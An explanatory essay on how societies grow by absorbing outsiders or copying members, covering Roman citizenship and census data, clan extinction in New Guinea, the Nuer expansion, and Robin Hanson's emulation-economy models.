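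Polybius reports that in 225 BC, when a Gallic army was about to invade, Rome could draw on more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry. Romans and Campanians on the rolls made up 273,000 of these men. Polybius lists the armies in the field and then the men on the registers, and he may have counted some men twice. Karwansaray Publishers' *The Battle of Telamon, 225 BC (part 1)* adjusts for the overlap and estimates that about 220,000 Romans and 285,000 allies were of an age to serve in the field.

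On those lower figures, allies made up 56 percent of the men available. Livy estimated that Hannibal's army killed about 50,000 of Rome's soldiers at Cannae in 216 BC, or about a tenth of the adjusted total. Sparta had lost only 400 Spartiates at Leuctra, but that was more than a third of all it had. Aristotle wrote that Sparta "sank under a single defeat", whereas Rome raised new armies after Cannae and won the war.

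### The Social War and the census

By the late second century BC the allies had fought in Rome's overseas conquests for generations, and many wanted citizenship, but Roman voters repeatedly refused. In 122 BC the consul Gaius Fannius warned voters that if the Latins became citizens, they would take voters' places at assemblies and festivals. When another proposal failed in 91 BC, many of the allies revolted. In the Social War that followed (from *socii*, Latin for allies), Rome fought men it had trained alongside its own legions. It ended most of the fighting by passing laws in 90 and 89 BC that gave citizenship to nearly all of Italy south of the Po.

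The surviving census totals, collected in *Roman population size* (Scheidel 2007), show the effect. The growth rates here are calculated from those totals, using 910,000 for 70/69 BC, although some sources give 900,000.

| Census | Registered citizens | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 115/114 BC | 394,336 | |
| 86/85 BC | 463,000 | 0.6% |
| 70/69 BC | 910,000 | 4.2% |
| 28 BC | 4,063,000 | 3.6% |
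| 8 BC | 4,233,000 | 0.2% |
| AD 14 | 4,937,000 | 0.7% |
| AD 47 | 5,984,072 | 0.6% |

Between 115/114 and 70/69 BC, Rome's register grew by a factor of 2.31. This is 1.9 percent a year, or a doubling in 37 years, which is about as fast as Sparta's citizen body had shrunk.

This is less than half the Hutterite rate, so births alone could in principle have produced it, but not in Roman conditions. Even at 0.8 percent a year, a good rate for the ancient world, 394,336 citizens would have grown to only about 565,000 by 70/69 BC. The other 345,000 or so must have come mainly from admitting outsiders. Admission probably added more than that, because many citizens died in the Social War and the civil war after it.

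The register grew unevenly over those 45 years. The allies received citizenship around 89 BC, but the register had hardly grown three years later. It then grew by 4.2 percent a year for sixteen years, slightly faster than the Hutterite population. The laws had made hundreds of thousands of men citizens almost at once, but the censors took until 70/69 BC to enter them.

The censors probably missed many citizens even then. Brewminate's *The Census in Ancient Rome, 225 to 28 BCE*, a reprint of an older study, estimates that Italy had about three non-citizens for every citizen, and that this ratio changed little before the Social War. Admitting them all should have produced about 1.6 million citizens, but the censors counted only a little over half that number. If the ratio was only two to one, they counted about three-quarters of the expected total.

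### What the censors counted

The Roman census is still the best set of population figures from the ancient world. According to ACOUP's *How Many People?* (2023), officials recorded the members, ages and property of each citizen household for conscription and, until 167 BC, for taxing citizens in Italy. But the census total rose more than fourfold between 70/69 and 28 BC. Julius Caesar's grant of citizenship to the people north of the Po in 49 BC explains only part of this increase. According to Live Science's *Ancient Rome's Real Population Revealed*, a doubling or tripling remains unexplained after allowing for the new citizens of Italy.

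Historians have proposed two main answers. Karl Julius Beloch and Peter Brunt held that the Republic's census figures covered adult men and that Augustus, the first emperor, added women and children. Men over 17 make up about 30 percent of a population with high mortality, so the 4,063,000 people of 28 BC would include some 1.25 million men. The number of men would then have grown by about 0.8 percent a year since 70/69 BC, which is quite possible given the new citizens from the north. This reading, which Scheidel calls the low count, gives Italy between 5.5 and 6.5 million people under Augustus.

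Elio Lo Cascio and others defend the high count, which takes the census totals to refer to adult men throughout. If so, the earlier censuses must have missed huge numbers of citizens, and Italy must have had at least 16 million people by AD 14.

Both the high and the low count have problems. Scheidel points out that the high count implies the Italian peninsula had about as many people as in the middle or late nineteenth century. If the rest of the empire was equally crowded, it held up to 160 million. The low count implies that northern Italy had four times as many people in 1300 as under Augustus. Saskia Hin has suggested that the census covered legally independent people, including widows and orphans. If Augustus began to publish their numbers along with those of the men, Rome had about 10 million citizens in 28 BC. Scheidel leaves the question open.

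The dispute affects the rise from 394,336 to 910,000 less, because on both main views the two totals cover the same kind of people. That rise is uncertain because it is unclear how many people the censors missed. The later jump to four million cannot be used to measure how fast Rome absorbed outsiders.

### Claudius on Sparta and Athens

In AD 48 the leading men of northern and central Gaul, who were already Roman citizens, asked for the right to hold office at Rome and so enter the Senate. According to Tacitus, in *Admitting Provincials to the Senate, 48 CE*, the emperor Claudius's advisers objected that Italy could fill its own Senate, that rich Gauls would crowd out the poorer senators, and that the applicants' grandfathers had fought Julius Caesar.

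Claudius replied that Rome had always taken in talented outsiders, including his own Sabine ancestor. Old enemies such as the Samnites had humiliated Rome as badly as the Gauls had, but were now Romans. He argued that Sparta and Athens came to ruin because "they spurned from them as aliens those whom they had conquered". Romulus, by contrast, had fought several peoples and made them citizens on the same day. The Senate agreed, and the Aedui, old allies of Rome, were the first Gauls to benefit.

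It isn't certain that Claudius made the comparison with Sparta and Athens. The part of Claudius's *Speech to the Senate* that survives, on a bronze tablet from Lyon, mentions neither city. Malloch, in *Tacitus and the Speech of Claudius on the Tabula Lugdunensis*, estimates that about half the tablet is missing. He also shows that Tacitus kept the speech's main ideas but moved the emphasis from changes in Rome's constitution to its history of absorbing foreigners. The comparison may have been in a lost passage, or Tacitus may have added it.

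The argument that Sparta declined because it didn't admit outsiders is only partly right. Sparta kept the helots as serfs, and the Thebans crippled it after Leuctra by freeing those of Messenia. But Sparta had dominated southern Greece for more than a century and a half under the same policy, because helot labour gave its citizens time to train for war. It could also have avoided much of its decline without admitting any helots, by letting citizens' sons keep their citizenship when they became poor.

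Athens fits this pattern less well. It restricted citizenship to people with two Athenian parents in 451 BC and increasingly treated its allies as subjects. But a plague killed perhaps a quarter or more of its people in the 420s, an expedition to Sicily ended in disaster in 413, and Persian money paid for the fleet that defeated it in 405. A more generous citizenship law would not have prevented the plague, though it might have kept some allies from revolting.

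Carthage does not fit Claudius's argument well. It shared citizenship with few of its subjects and filled its armies with levies, allies and mercenaries, yet ACOUP's *Raising Carthaginian Armies, Part I* estimates that it had about 165,000 men under arms in 215 BC. Carthage lost the war, but it could evidently raise very large forces without making its soldiers citizens.

Rome's own history doesn't quite fit either. It conquered most of the Mediterranean coast between 264 and 133 BC, when the majority of free Italians were still not citizens. Rome relied on their military service in those years, and that was enough until they demanded more. Claudius was right that Rome's openness gave it an enormous reserve of men, but admitting outsiders to the army mattered most for conquest.

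### The costs of taking people in

Assimilation takes time, and a state that admits people quickly will contain many who don't yet share its customs. Suppose it grows only by admission, at a continuous rate g, and that one in every s of the unassimilated members comes to share its customs each year. If this goes on for long enough, the unassimilated share of the population settles at

g × s/(1 + g × s)

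With s at 30, so that newcomers take thirty years on average, growth of 0.5 percent a year leaves 13 percent unassimilated. At 1.9 percent the share is 36 percent, and at 4.2 percent it is 56 percent. Faster admission therefore weakens the traits that made the group distinct, unless the newcomers also change faster. (A captured chip can run its new owner's model as soon as the owner loads it.)

Rome often extended citizenship slowly. Fundi and Formiae received citizenship without the vote in 338 BC and did not get the vote until 188 BC. Provincials in the empire's auxiliary regiments usually served 25 years before they became citizens, which gave them plenty of time to learn Latin and get used to Roman discipline.

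Even long membership didn't guarantee loyalty. Capua had held citizenship without the vote for over a century when it went over to Hannibal in 216 BC, while the Latin colonies, whose people were not Roman citizens, stayed loyal. Arminius, a German chief's son, had become a Roman citizen and learned how the Roman army fought while commanding its auxiliary troops. In AD 9 he led three legions into an ambush and destroyed them.

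Admitting outsiders could also weaken existing citizens' votes. After the Social War, Roman politicians tried to confine the new citizens to a few voting districts so that their votes would count for little. In 88 BC the tribune Sulpicius proposed to spread them across all the districts, and the struggle over his programme ended with the general Sulla marching his army into Rome. The Nuer of southern Sudan, who absorbed large numbers of their Dinka neighbours, had no fixed voting system to fight over.

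Over time, admitting outsiders changed who the Romans were. Trajan, who became emperor in AD 98, came from Spain, and Malloch notes that Tacitus may have come from southern Gaul. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly every free person in the empire. Bruce Frier, quoted by Scheidel, estimates that the empire had about 61 million people half a century earlier, so Caracalla probably created tens of millions of citizens.

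Caracalla's grant of citizenship brought in no new people, because the recipients already lived under Roman rule. The historian Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, thought that Caracalla wanted more people to pay the taxes that fell only on citizens. After the grant, the army could no longer offer citizenship as a reward to most provincial recruits. By then, judges were also increasingly giving poor citizens punishments from which citizenship had once protected them.

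Many of the new citizens spoke Greek and went on speaking it. The people of Constantinople still called themselves Romans when the Ottomans took the city in 1453.

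## New Guinea and the Nuer: how fast one society's customs replaced another's

The Nuer, a cattle-keeping people of southern Sudan, roughly quadrupled their territory in seventy years of the nineteenth century. They took most of the new land from the neighbouring Dinka, many of whom became Nuer. Clans in the New Guinea highlands also fought constantly, and the members of a beaten clan often scattered permanently among their neighbours. Anthropologists recorded both cases in enough detail to estimate how fast competition between small societies spreads a way of life. In New Guinea, a custom would have taken some 500 to 1,000 years to spread from one clan to most of the clans around it. The Nuer gained land about three times as fast as that rate implies.

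### Clan extinction in the New Guinea highlands

Many customs help a group but disadvantage the person who follows them. A man who stands his ground in battle, for example, protects his clan by putting himself in more danger. Darwin thought tribes with many such men would beat tribes with few, so courage and loyalty would spread. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, defend a version of this idea in which the winners spread their customs rather than their genes. They admit that it is controversial, and that most evolutionary biologists have other explanations for cooperation that disadvantages the individual.

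In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether the process could be fast enough to matter. They searched ethnographers' reports from New Guinea for areas where someone had recorded how many local groups there were, how many had died out, and over how many years. They then converted each count into a rate per 25-year generation.

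The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt estimated that 35 percent of men among the Mae Enga, in New Guinea's western highlands, died from causes related to war. Five of 14 Mae Enga clans died out in fifty years, or 18 percent per generation. Turchin's blog post *The New Guinea Puzzle*, which summarises the data, reports that extinction rates among the New Guinea peoples with usable records ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent per generation, with a median of 16.7 percent.

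These counts are small. The highest rate comes from a single extinction in ten years, in an area with perhaps only eight groups, and it would have been zero if that clan had survived a little longer.

A clan typically died out when it lost a war to a neighbour and its people fled to other clans where they had relatives. Most of them usually survived. Richerson and colleagues call this social extinction. It would be useless for spreading genes, because the losers carry theirs into the winning groups, but it can spread customs if the refugees adopt their hosts' way of life. If a clan of 400 scatters evenly among ten others of the same size, each host clan gains 40 people, who make up 9 percent of the enlarged clan and are under strong pressure to behave like everyone else.

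### From extinction rates to a spread time

Suppose that one clan in a hundred has a custom that makes it impossible to defeat, and that the other 99 percent die out at the median rate of 16.7 percent per generation. Surviving clans split to fill the empty places, and the new clans keep their parents' customs. In each generation, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then rises by a factor of

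1/(1 − 0.167) = 1.2

A custom that starts in 1 percent of clans takes ln(99)/ln(1.2), or about 25 generations (630 years), to reach half of them. It takes about 37 generations (930 years) to reach nine in ten.

| Clans that die out per generation | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 7,100 | 10,500 |
| 16.7% | 630 | 930 |
| 31.3% | 310 | 450 |

Soltis and his co-authors reached much the same answer. They concluded that a useful custom would need 20 to 40 generations, or 500 to 1,000 years, to spread from one group to most of the others nearby. That is too slow to explain changes that happen within a century or two, but fast enough to have shaped the large societies that grew up in the ten thousand years since farming began. (The calculation runs in generations, so it would finish much sooner for AI models, whose successors arrive within months.)

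The median case in the table overstates how fast a custom would spread, because it assumes that clans with the custom never die out. If the custom only halved the risk of dying out, it would take about 1,200 years to reach half of the clans. The calculation also assumes that any surviving clan can fill any empty place. In mountain valleys, only the neighbours can move in, so a custom that starts in one clan has only a few places to expand into at first.

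A bigger problem is that nobody observed a particular custom replacing others. Richerson and colleagues say that the New Guinea records had little information about which customs distinguished surviving clans from extinct ones. If clans mostly lost wars because of bad luck or poor allies, they could die out at 17 percent per generation forever without any custom spreading. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years is therefore a minimum based on the rate at which clans died out, and actual spread could have been much slower.

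### Clans and peoples

Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how states form, adds that clans are very small. Several clans make up a tribe, several tribes share a dialect, and the speakers of several dialects may make up a people such as the Enga. Most of the fighting was between clans of the same people, which already shared a language and most of their customs.

Whole peoples rarely disappeared. New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, although farming there is almost as old as in the Fertile Crescent. A people that kept the advantage calculated above for all that time could have taken over the island several times.

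Turchin argues that New Guinea's steep mountains and thick forest kept wars small, so a clan could take a neighbouring valley but no people could take a whole province. On the Eurasian steppe, speakers of Iranian languages, then Turkic and Mongolic nomads, and finally Russians each spread over thousands of kilometres. The terrain explanation helps Turchin defend his view that war created large states, since New Guinea had plenty of war and no states. One reader of his post suggested another explanation, that root crops are harder to tax than grain, which has to be harvested and stored where a tax collector can see it. Whatever the reason, a measurement taken among clans can't be applied to whole peoples.

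### Imitation of successful neighbours

Customs can also spread without war, when people copy neighbours who are doing well. Boyd and Richerson (2002) modelled this mathematically in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*. They started from a standard equation for imitation in a single population, in which a behaviour becomes more common when it brings greater benefits than the alternative. They then divided the population into groups whose members can sometimes see how people in other groups are doing.

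A norm might require everyone in a clan to help guard the gardens. If only a few people follow it, they lose sleep and the gardens get raided anyway. If most people follow it, the gardens are safe and anyone who shirks gets into trouble. If people benefit from following the norm only when more than 40% of the clan does, a clan that starts at 10% will slide back to zero, even though all its members would be better off at 100%.

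Such a clan can stay stuck indefinitely if it is isolated. But if the clan next door guards its gardens and has more pigs as a result, some people will copy it. Once these imitators push p past 0.4, the rest of the clan has its own reasons to join in. The clans on its other side can then copy it in turn. If each clan took ten years to follow its neighbour, the norm would travel along a chain of thirty clans in 300 years without any clan dying out.

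Boyd and Richerson found that helpful norms can spread rapidly in this way under plausible conditions. Useful norms from different groups can also combine in one group, which is harder when a winning clan replaces a losing clan and everything it knew.

Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this is group selection at all, since a norm can only take hold in a new group if it benefits the individuals who adopt it. That's a fair question about what to call the process, but the answer doesn't change how fast the norm spreads.

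A real example is the Enga's Tee cycle, a system of ceremonial exchange in which clans passed pigs and other wealth along chains of partners. By the time Europeans arrived, it included about 355 clans and 40,000 people. According to Enga oral traditions, the cycle grew after the sweet potato arrived, probably within the last four centuries. At the Mae Enga extinction rate, clan replacement would have taken about 740 years to spread a custom from one clan to half of those 355.

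Imitation helps an expansionist people much less than conquest does. A clan that copies its neighbour's way of guarding gardens keeps its own land and name, and becomes harder to defeat. If the copied custom is what made the neighbour strong, the neighbour loses its advantage.

### The Nuer expansion

The Nuer and the Dinka live on flat grassland around the White Nile and its tributaries, with no mountains to block an army. Both herd cattle, and in the nineteenth century they had much the same tools and weapons. *The Nuer Conquest* (Kelly 1985) reports that the Nuer increased their territory fourfold between about 1820 and 1890. This is growth of 2.0 percent a year, or a doubling every 35 years.

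Kelly traces the expansion to bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's family. Nuer custom required more cattle than Dinka custom did, so Nuer families tried to keep more than they needed for food. These herds had to survive the dry season on the limited pasture near rivers and swamps.

Suppose every family tries to keep enough cattle for one bridewealth payment. A thousand families then need 30,000 cattle if a marriage costs 30, but only 15,000 if it costs 15. On the same pasture, the people with the higher bridewealth run out of room at half the population. They could be short of land even when it would easily have fed them, like the Spartans, whose citizen numbers depended on the supply of large estates. Raiding the Dinka brought in cattle as well as pasture. A young man with captured cattle could afford to marry, and a generation later his sons would need cattle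 too.

Bridewealth also made the Nuer stronger in war. According to Richerson and colleagues, who rely on Kelly's work, Nuer marriage customs held together larger tribes than the Dinka had, so the Nuer could send more men into a fight. The same custom therefore gave the Nuer a reason to take land and enough men to do it, which makes them a clear example of an expansionist lineage.

### How Dinka became Nuer

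Many Dinka lineages survived their defeats and joined Nuer tribes. Nuer families also took captives and adopted the boys into their own lineages. The Nuer had no state that could make defeated enemies citizens by law, as Rome had done, and absorbed them one household at a time.

Nobody counted the Nuer in 1820 or 1890, but a rough calculation shows how much absorption could have contributed to their growth. At 0.8 percent a year, the same rate as in the Roman example, births would have multiplied the Nuer by 1.75 in seventy years. If the conquered land ended up as densely settled as the old land, their population must have quadrupled, with about 56 percent of it coming from outside. If their big herds kept them at half their earlier density, the population only doubled, with about 12 percent coming from outside. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Nuer in the 1930s,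 thought that people of Dinka descent probably made up at least half of most tribes, which is much closer to the higher figure.

Some Dinka rose to high positions among the Nuer. Deng Laka was born to a family of Dinka refugees living among the Gaawar, a Nuer tribe. A powerful Gaawar man, Nuaar Mer, captured Deng Laka's mother and sisters and sold them into slavery. In 1879 Deng Laka led the force that overthrew Nuaar Mer. He became a prophet, ended a feud between two sections of the Gaawar, and led the Nuer to victory over the Twic Dinka and their Arab allies.

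Johnson (1982), in *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars*, found that the Nuer normally absorbed Dinka in the eastern valleys of the Sobat and Zaraf rivers. The conquest itself involved fighting, but afterwards individual Dinka became part of Nuer society and politics. Johnson disputes the usual picture of two peoples always at war.

### Disputes over the records and the causes

The Anglo-Egyptian government took control of the Sudan in 1898, after the expansion was over. Its early officials were preoccupied with deciding which of their new subjects were loyal and which were hostile, and they wrote their reports with that in mind. Evans-Pritchard arrived more than a century after the first Nuer moved east. Historians therefore have to piece together the borders of 1820 from oral history and a few travellers' accounts, and the fourfold increase could be off by a fair amount. Growth would be 1.6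 percent a year if the true increase was threefold and 2.3 percent if it was fivefold, so the estimate of the general speed is fairly safe.

The causes are less certain. In 1961, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the Nuer won because of the way their lineages combined. Two brothers who quarreled would still unite against a cousin, and all three would unite against a more distant lineage. Against the Dinka, this could bring together thousands of men who had no common ruler. Sahlins's theory explains the Nuer's victories better than their desire for so much land, while Kelly's covers both. *Ecology and Conquest* (1990), a critical article in the journal *Ethnology*, compares the predictions of Kelly's theory with the available data.

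Slave raids complicate every explanation of the Nuer expansion. From the middle of the century, merchants from the north raided the region for slaves and ivory, and some had Nuer allies, including Nuaar Mer. Dinka communities that lost people to the traders would have found it harder to defend their pastures, so some of the land the Nuer gained may owe little to Nuer customs.

### How long an advantage has to last

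At the median extinction rate, the best possible custom in New Guinea gave its clans an advantage of about 0.7 percent a year. The Nuer advantage would have been 2.0 percent a year if the land held by other peoples had stayed constant, but it was somewhat larger because the Dinka were losing the land the Nuer gained. By the formula for changing shares, a lineage that starts at 1 percent of the total needs about 630 years to reach half at the New Guinea rate and about 230 years at 2.0 percent.

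The Nuer expansion lasted seventy years. A people that started with 1 percent of a region and expanded at 2.0 percent a year for that long would end up with about 4 percent. The Nuer became a major power because they were already numerous when they started and could use the people they defeated.

The Dinka had also grown by absorbing others before the Nuer did. Their oral histories say that they gained much of their population this way after they arrived in the south. Although the Dinka lost a lot of land in the nineteenth century, they still outnumber the Nuer in South Sudan today by about two to one.

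## Hanson's emulation economy: a population that grows by copying

The Nuer and the Romans could add adults quickly only by taking them from other peoples. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written since 1994 about a population that could produce its own trained adults in minutes. Its members would be emulations, or ems, software copies of particular human brains that behave as those people would. Nobody has made one. Hanson concluded that ems' wages would fall to roughly the cost of running them, that their numbers would then grow as fast as factories could make computers, and that most of them would be copies of a small number of people.

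### Why an em would copy herself

Hanson (1994), who then called ems "uploads", assumed in *If Uploads Come First* that copying an intelligence would be easier than designing one from scratch. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new kind of machine without understanding how the program works. Similarly, engineers might learn how each small part of a brain responds to its inputs, scan a whole brain to record the parts and their connections, and run the result on a computer. They could do this with very little idea of how the brain as a whole thinks.

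His main example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload and is offered money to pay for a copy of herself. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy would have to build a new life without them. She doesn't particularly want there to be more people like herself, but she might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. The copy could practise law straight away, so she mainly has to judge whether its wages would cover a tolerable standard of living.

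The copy wouldn't need savings. If lawyers earn well above the least she would accept, a lender can pay for the new computer and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings. The lawyer and her copies can keep making copies this way until pay for contract lawyers falls to the lowest amount at which she still thinks life worth living.

Hanson's argument holds even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, as long as the willing ones are too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. By the end, there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one woman.

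Hanson expected some delays before uploads displaced workers. Uploads without good bodies could do only some jobs at first, and learning new ones would take time because people learn most of a job by working with colleagues. A huge family of copies might also think too much alike for work that needs originality. But if no upload knew a trade, one could borrow money to learn it and then copy itself, so he thought uploads would eventually displace workers in those trades too.

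### The Malthusian model with hardware for land

In the valley of the first section, every farmer needed land. Here every em needs a unit of hardware, so the number of ems, N, can't exceed the number of units. Let c be the full cost of one em per year, which covers both making the hardware (spread over its working life) and running it. The wage, w, falls as more ems compete for the same work. With N in millions and the same exponent as in the valley, a = 0.5, the wage is

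w = W/N^0.5

where W is the wage when one million ems are at work. As long as w is above c, someone can profit from another copy. Ems therefore fill every free unit at once, and factories build more. Growth stops when w has fallen to c, which happens at

N* = (W/c)²

After the valley's farmers doubled their land, their population took four generations to approach its new level. Ems have no childhood, so their population reaches its new level as soon as the hardware is running.

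Suppose W is $60,000 and c is $15,000, half for hardware and half for energy and cooling. The prices are invented, but the even split is based on *The Age of Em*, where Hanson (2016) expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware.

| Situation | Cost per em per year | Ems at work | Wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories have built only 4 million units | $15,000 | 4 million | $30,000 | $120 billion |
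| Factories have caught up | $15,000 | 16 million | $15,000 | $240 billion |
| The price of hardware halves | $11,250 | 28 million | $11,250 | $320 billion |
| Power and cooling halve in price too | $7,500 | 64 million | $7,500 | $480 billion |

In the first row the wage is twice the cost, but the ems bid against one another for the scarce hardware until its owners collect the whole difference, much as landlords do in crowded farming country. This profit gives the owners a reason to order more hardware. If the stock of hardware doubled every year, the number of ems would grow from 4 million to 16 million in two years. The American population, growing at 3 percent a year, would have taken about 46 years to quadruple.

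When hardware halves in price, each em earns 25 percent less, but there are 78 percent more of them, so their total pay rises by a third. Cheaper hardware has the same effect as a fall in the cost of raising a child in the valley, which would leave more people there, each of them poorer.

In every row after the first, this work pays too little to support a person who needs $20,000 a year to live. Hanson thinks people could still live comfortably on their investments, because they would own much of the hardware and the companies.

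Hanson expects wages to fall toward the cost of hardware and utilities, but not all the way to it. Once 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to the resulting minds, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of that cost. The number of ems also depends on their speed, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to how fast it runs. The hardware for one em at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand ems at human speed.

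### Machines as complements, then as substitutes

The example holds the rest of the economy fixed. In a paper from 1998, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a standard growth model and let everything grow together. Output per year is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of H, human workers, and U, machines that can do a person's job. Investors can buy either kind of computer, and they choose whichever pays better.

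While computers are expensive, a machine worker would earn less than an ordinary computer bought for the same money, so nobody builds one and U is zero. Ordinary computers complement labour in this period by making people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the return on them is no better than on ordinary computers. This ties wages to the price of a computer, so wages start to fall as fast as that price.

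Let g_A be the growth rate of technology, g_H that of the human population and d the rate at which computer prices fall. Before the change, the economy grows at

g = (g_A + α × g_H + γ × d)/(1 − β − γ)

Afterwards human labour no longer matters, and computers take over its share:

g = (g_A + (α + γ) × d)/(1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson used values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology growth of 1 percent a year, population growth of 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes d about 0.35. The first formula gives economic growth of 4.3 percent a year, or a doubling every 16 years. The second gives 45 percent, or a doubling every 18 months. If customers insist on people for some services, so that humans keep a fifth of labour's former share, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it.

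The number of machine workers grows even faster than the economy, because total wages grow with the economy while each machine's wage halves every two years. With these values, the number of workers grows at about 80 percent a year and doubles in a little over ten months.

Another version of the model lets machines take over jobs one at a time, as they do in the real economy. If the human advantage is three times as great in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years, provided that output per person grew by 22 percent a year. Wages could rise for a long time before they fell, so high wages today are not evidence against the theory.

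The faster growth depends heavily on d. If computer prices stopped falling, the second formula would give growth of 4.3 percent a year, the same as before machines took over. Hanson also assumed that factories could deliver any quantity of hardware instantly, which chip factories can't. But he assumed strongly diminishing returns even when every input grows together, which lowers the growth estimate, and he notes that growth theory often assumes constant or increasing returns. With product shares 20 percent higher, the economy would double in less than six months.

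### The growth eras and the one-month forecast

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson settled on an economy that doubles every month, much faster than the 1998 model implies. The main support for this rate is the very long history of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He found three eras of roughly steady growth and, for comparison, added the earlier growth in the size of the largest animal brains.

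| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another era follows and speeds up growth by one of the same three factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The calculation doesn't refer to ems, but Hanson thinks they could cause the speedup, because factories could then make workers as fast as they make machines.

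The book's other argument starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the rest took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks (quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's criticism of the book, Econlib, 2016). This estimate is some evidence that machines could copy themselves quickly in a well-stocked workshop, but it leaves out the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply the workshop.

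The forecast from past eras is fragile too. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 percent for the version in the table. That model puts the next doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years, so the choice between two almost equally good fits can change the forecast by a factor of more than a hundred. His published range changed accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave one month to four years, while his December 2000 revision says only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

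The industrial era in the table has not fully arrived either. In the model, the new economy overtakes the old in 2020, when the formula implies world economic growth of about 5.5 percent a year. Actual growth in the 2010s was between 3 and 4 percent. Hanson did test both models on the data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred, which gives the forecast in weeks, predicted only 22-fold.

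The data are sparse. Before 10,000 BC the series has two estimates, both of population. For most later dates, the economic historian Brad De Long inferred output from population, and for the early farming period he used the same population figures as the economist Michael Kremer. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* describes the people who make such estimates as educated guessers with perhaps four or five surviving data points for every few centuries.

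Garfinkel was mainly testing a different theory, that growth has accelerated smoothly for thousands of years. He finds that a single speed-up around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, which also weakens Hanson's theory because one event can't establish a pattern. David Roodman, who defends the theory of smooth acceleration, objects that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago and have just taken a long time to become noticeable.

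Even steady exponential growth is in dispute. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, better technology would be very unlikely to double the economy in a month. This finding is less of a problem for the em economy, where most growth comes from making more workers and machines.

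The growth eras show that the economy's growth rate has changed enormously at least once, but they provide little basis for predicting a specific doubling time in weeks. The argument about wages and copies doesn't depend on the growth eras.

### A few large clans

A firm could spend years training one emulated lawyer and then copy her a million times, so the training would cost almost nothing per copy. If copies of the best lawyer charge no more than copies of other lawyers, clients have little reason to hire the second best. Copies of a few originals could therefore make up nearly all the workers in many trades.

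The number of people whose copies fill most jobs depends on how much scanning and computing cost when the first people are scanned. If scanning is expensive, or if computers are already so cheap that the first uploads run very fast, those uploads will gain a lot of experience before rivals appear. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost all jobs. He argued that a delay in uploading would make the result more unequal and the change more sudden, because hardware keeps getting cheaper.

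Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan. By 2016 he had raised the number, and expected the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Everyone would know each of these clans by a single name, such as "John". Their members would be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state today.

It takes thirty doublings to turn one original into a billion copies. At one doubling a month, Hanson's figure for the whole economy, that would take two and a half years. The Hutterites, who doubled about every 17 years at their fastest, would have needed 510 years to grow by the same factor.

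In Hanson's em economy, short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires before the day is over, often after an hour-long task. A clan could therefore grow and shrink enormously within a day, as long as it could rent the hardware.

### What kind of em spreads

Hanson mentions the Hutterites in a footnote to the 1994 essay. He thought that small minorities who value very large families might eventually dominate the human population, but that the world was changing too fast for this to happen soon. As the last three sections showed, such groups also tend to lose their customs over the generations. Uploads would avoid both problems because they could multiply as fast as the economy changes, and each copy would start with exactly the values of its original.

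Few capable people today would work for a subsistence wage. But as wages fell, only those willing to do so would keep making copies, and Hanson expected the few with the most extreme values to soon supply most of the population. Lenders would speed this up, because uploads content with very little are more likely to repay their loans. Selection would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. Some ventures pay well if they succeed but usually fail, and a copy that runs out of money loses its computer. An upload who regards that loss as no worse than forgetting a party can take many more such chances.

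Hanson expected the clans that grew over the long term to be those that invested wherever returns were highest, whether in copies, new skills or enough leisure to keep working well. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having lots of them would be numerous only for a while, because many of those copies wouldn't earn enough to cover their costs.

Suppose two clans of equal size earn 5 percent a month on their hardware. One reinvests all of it and doubles every 14 months. The other reinvests half, spends the rest on comforts and doubles every 28 months. After ten years the first clan is 18 times as large as the second. A third clan that borrows to make copies who can't pay their rent will outgrow both until its lenders stop lending.

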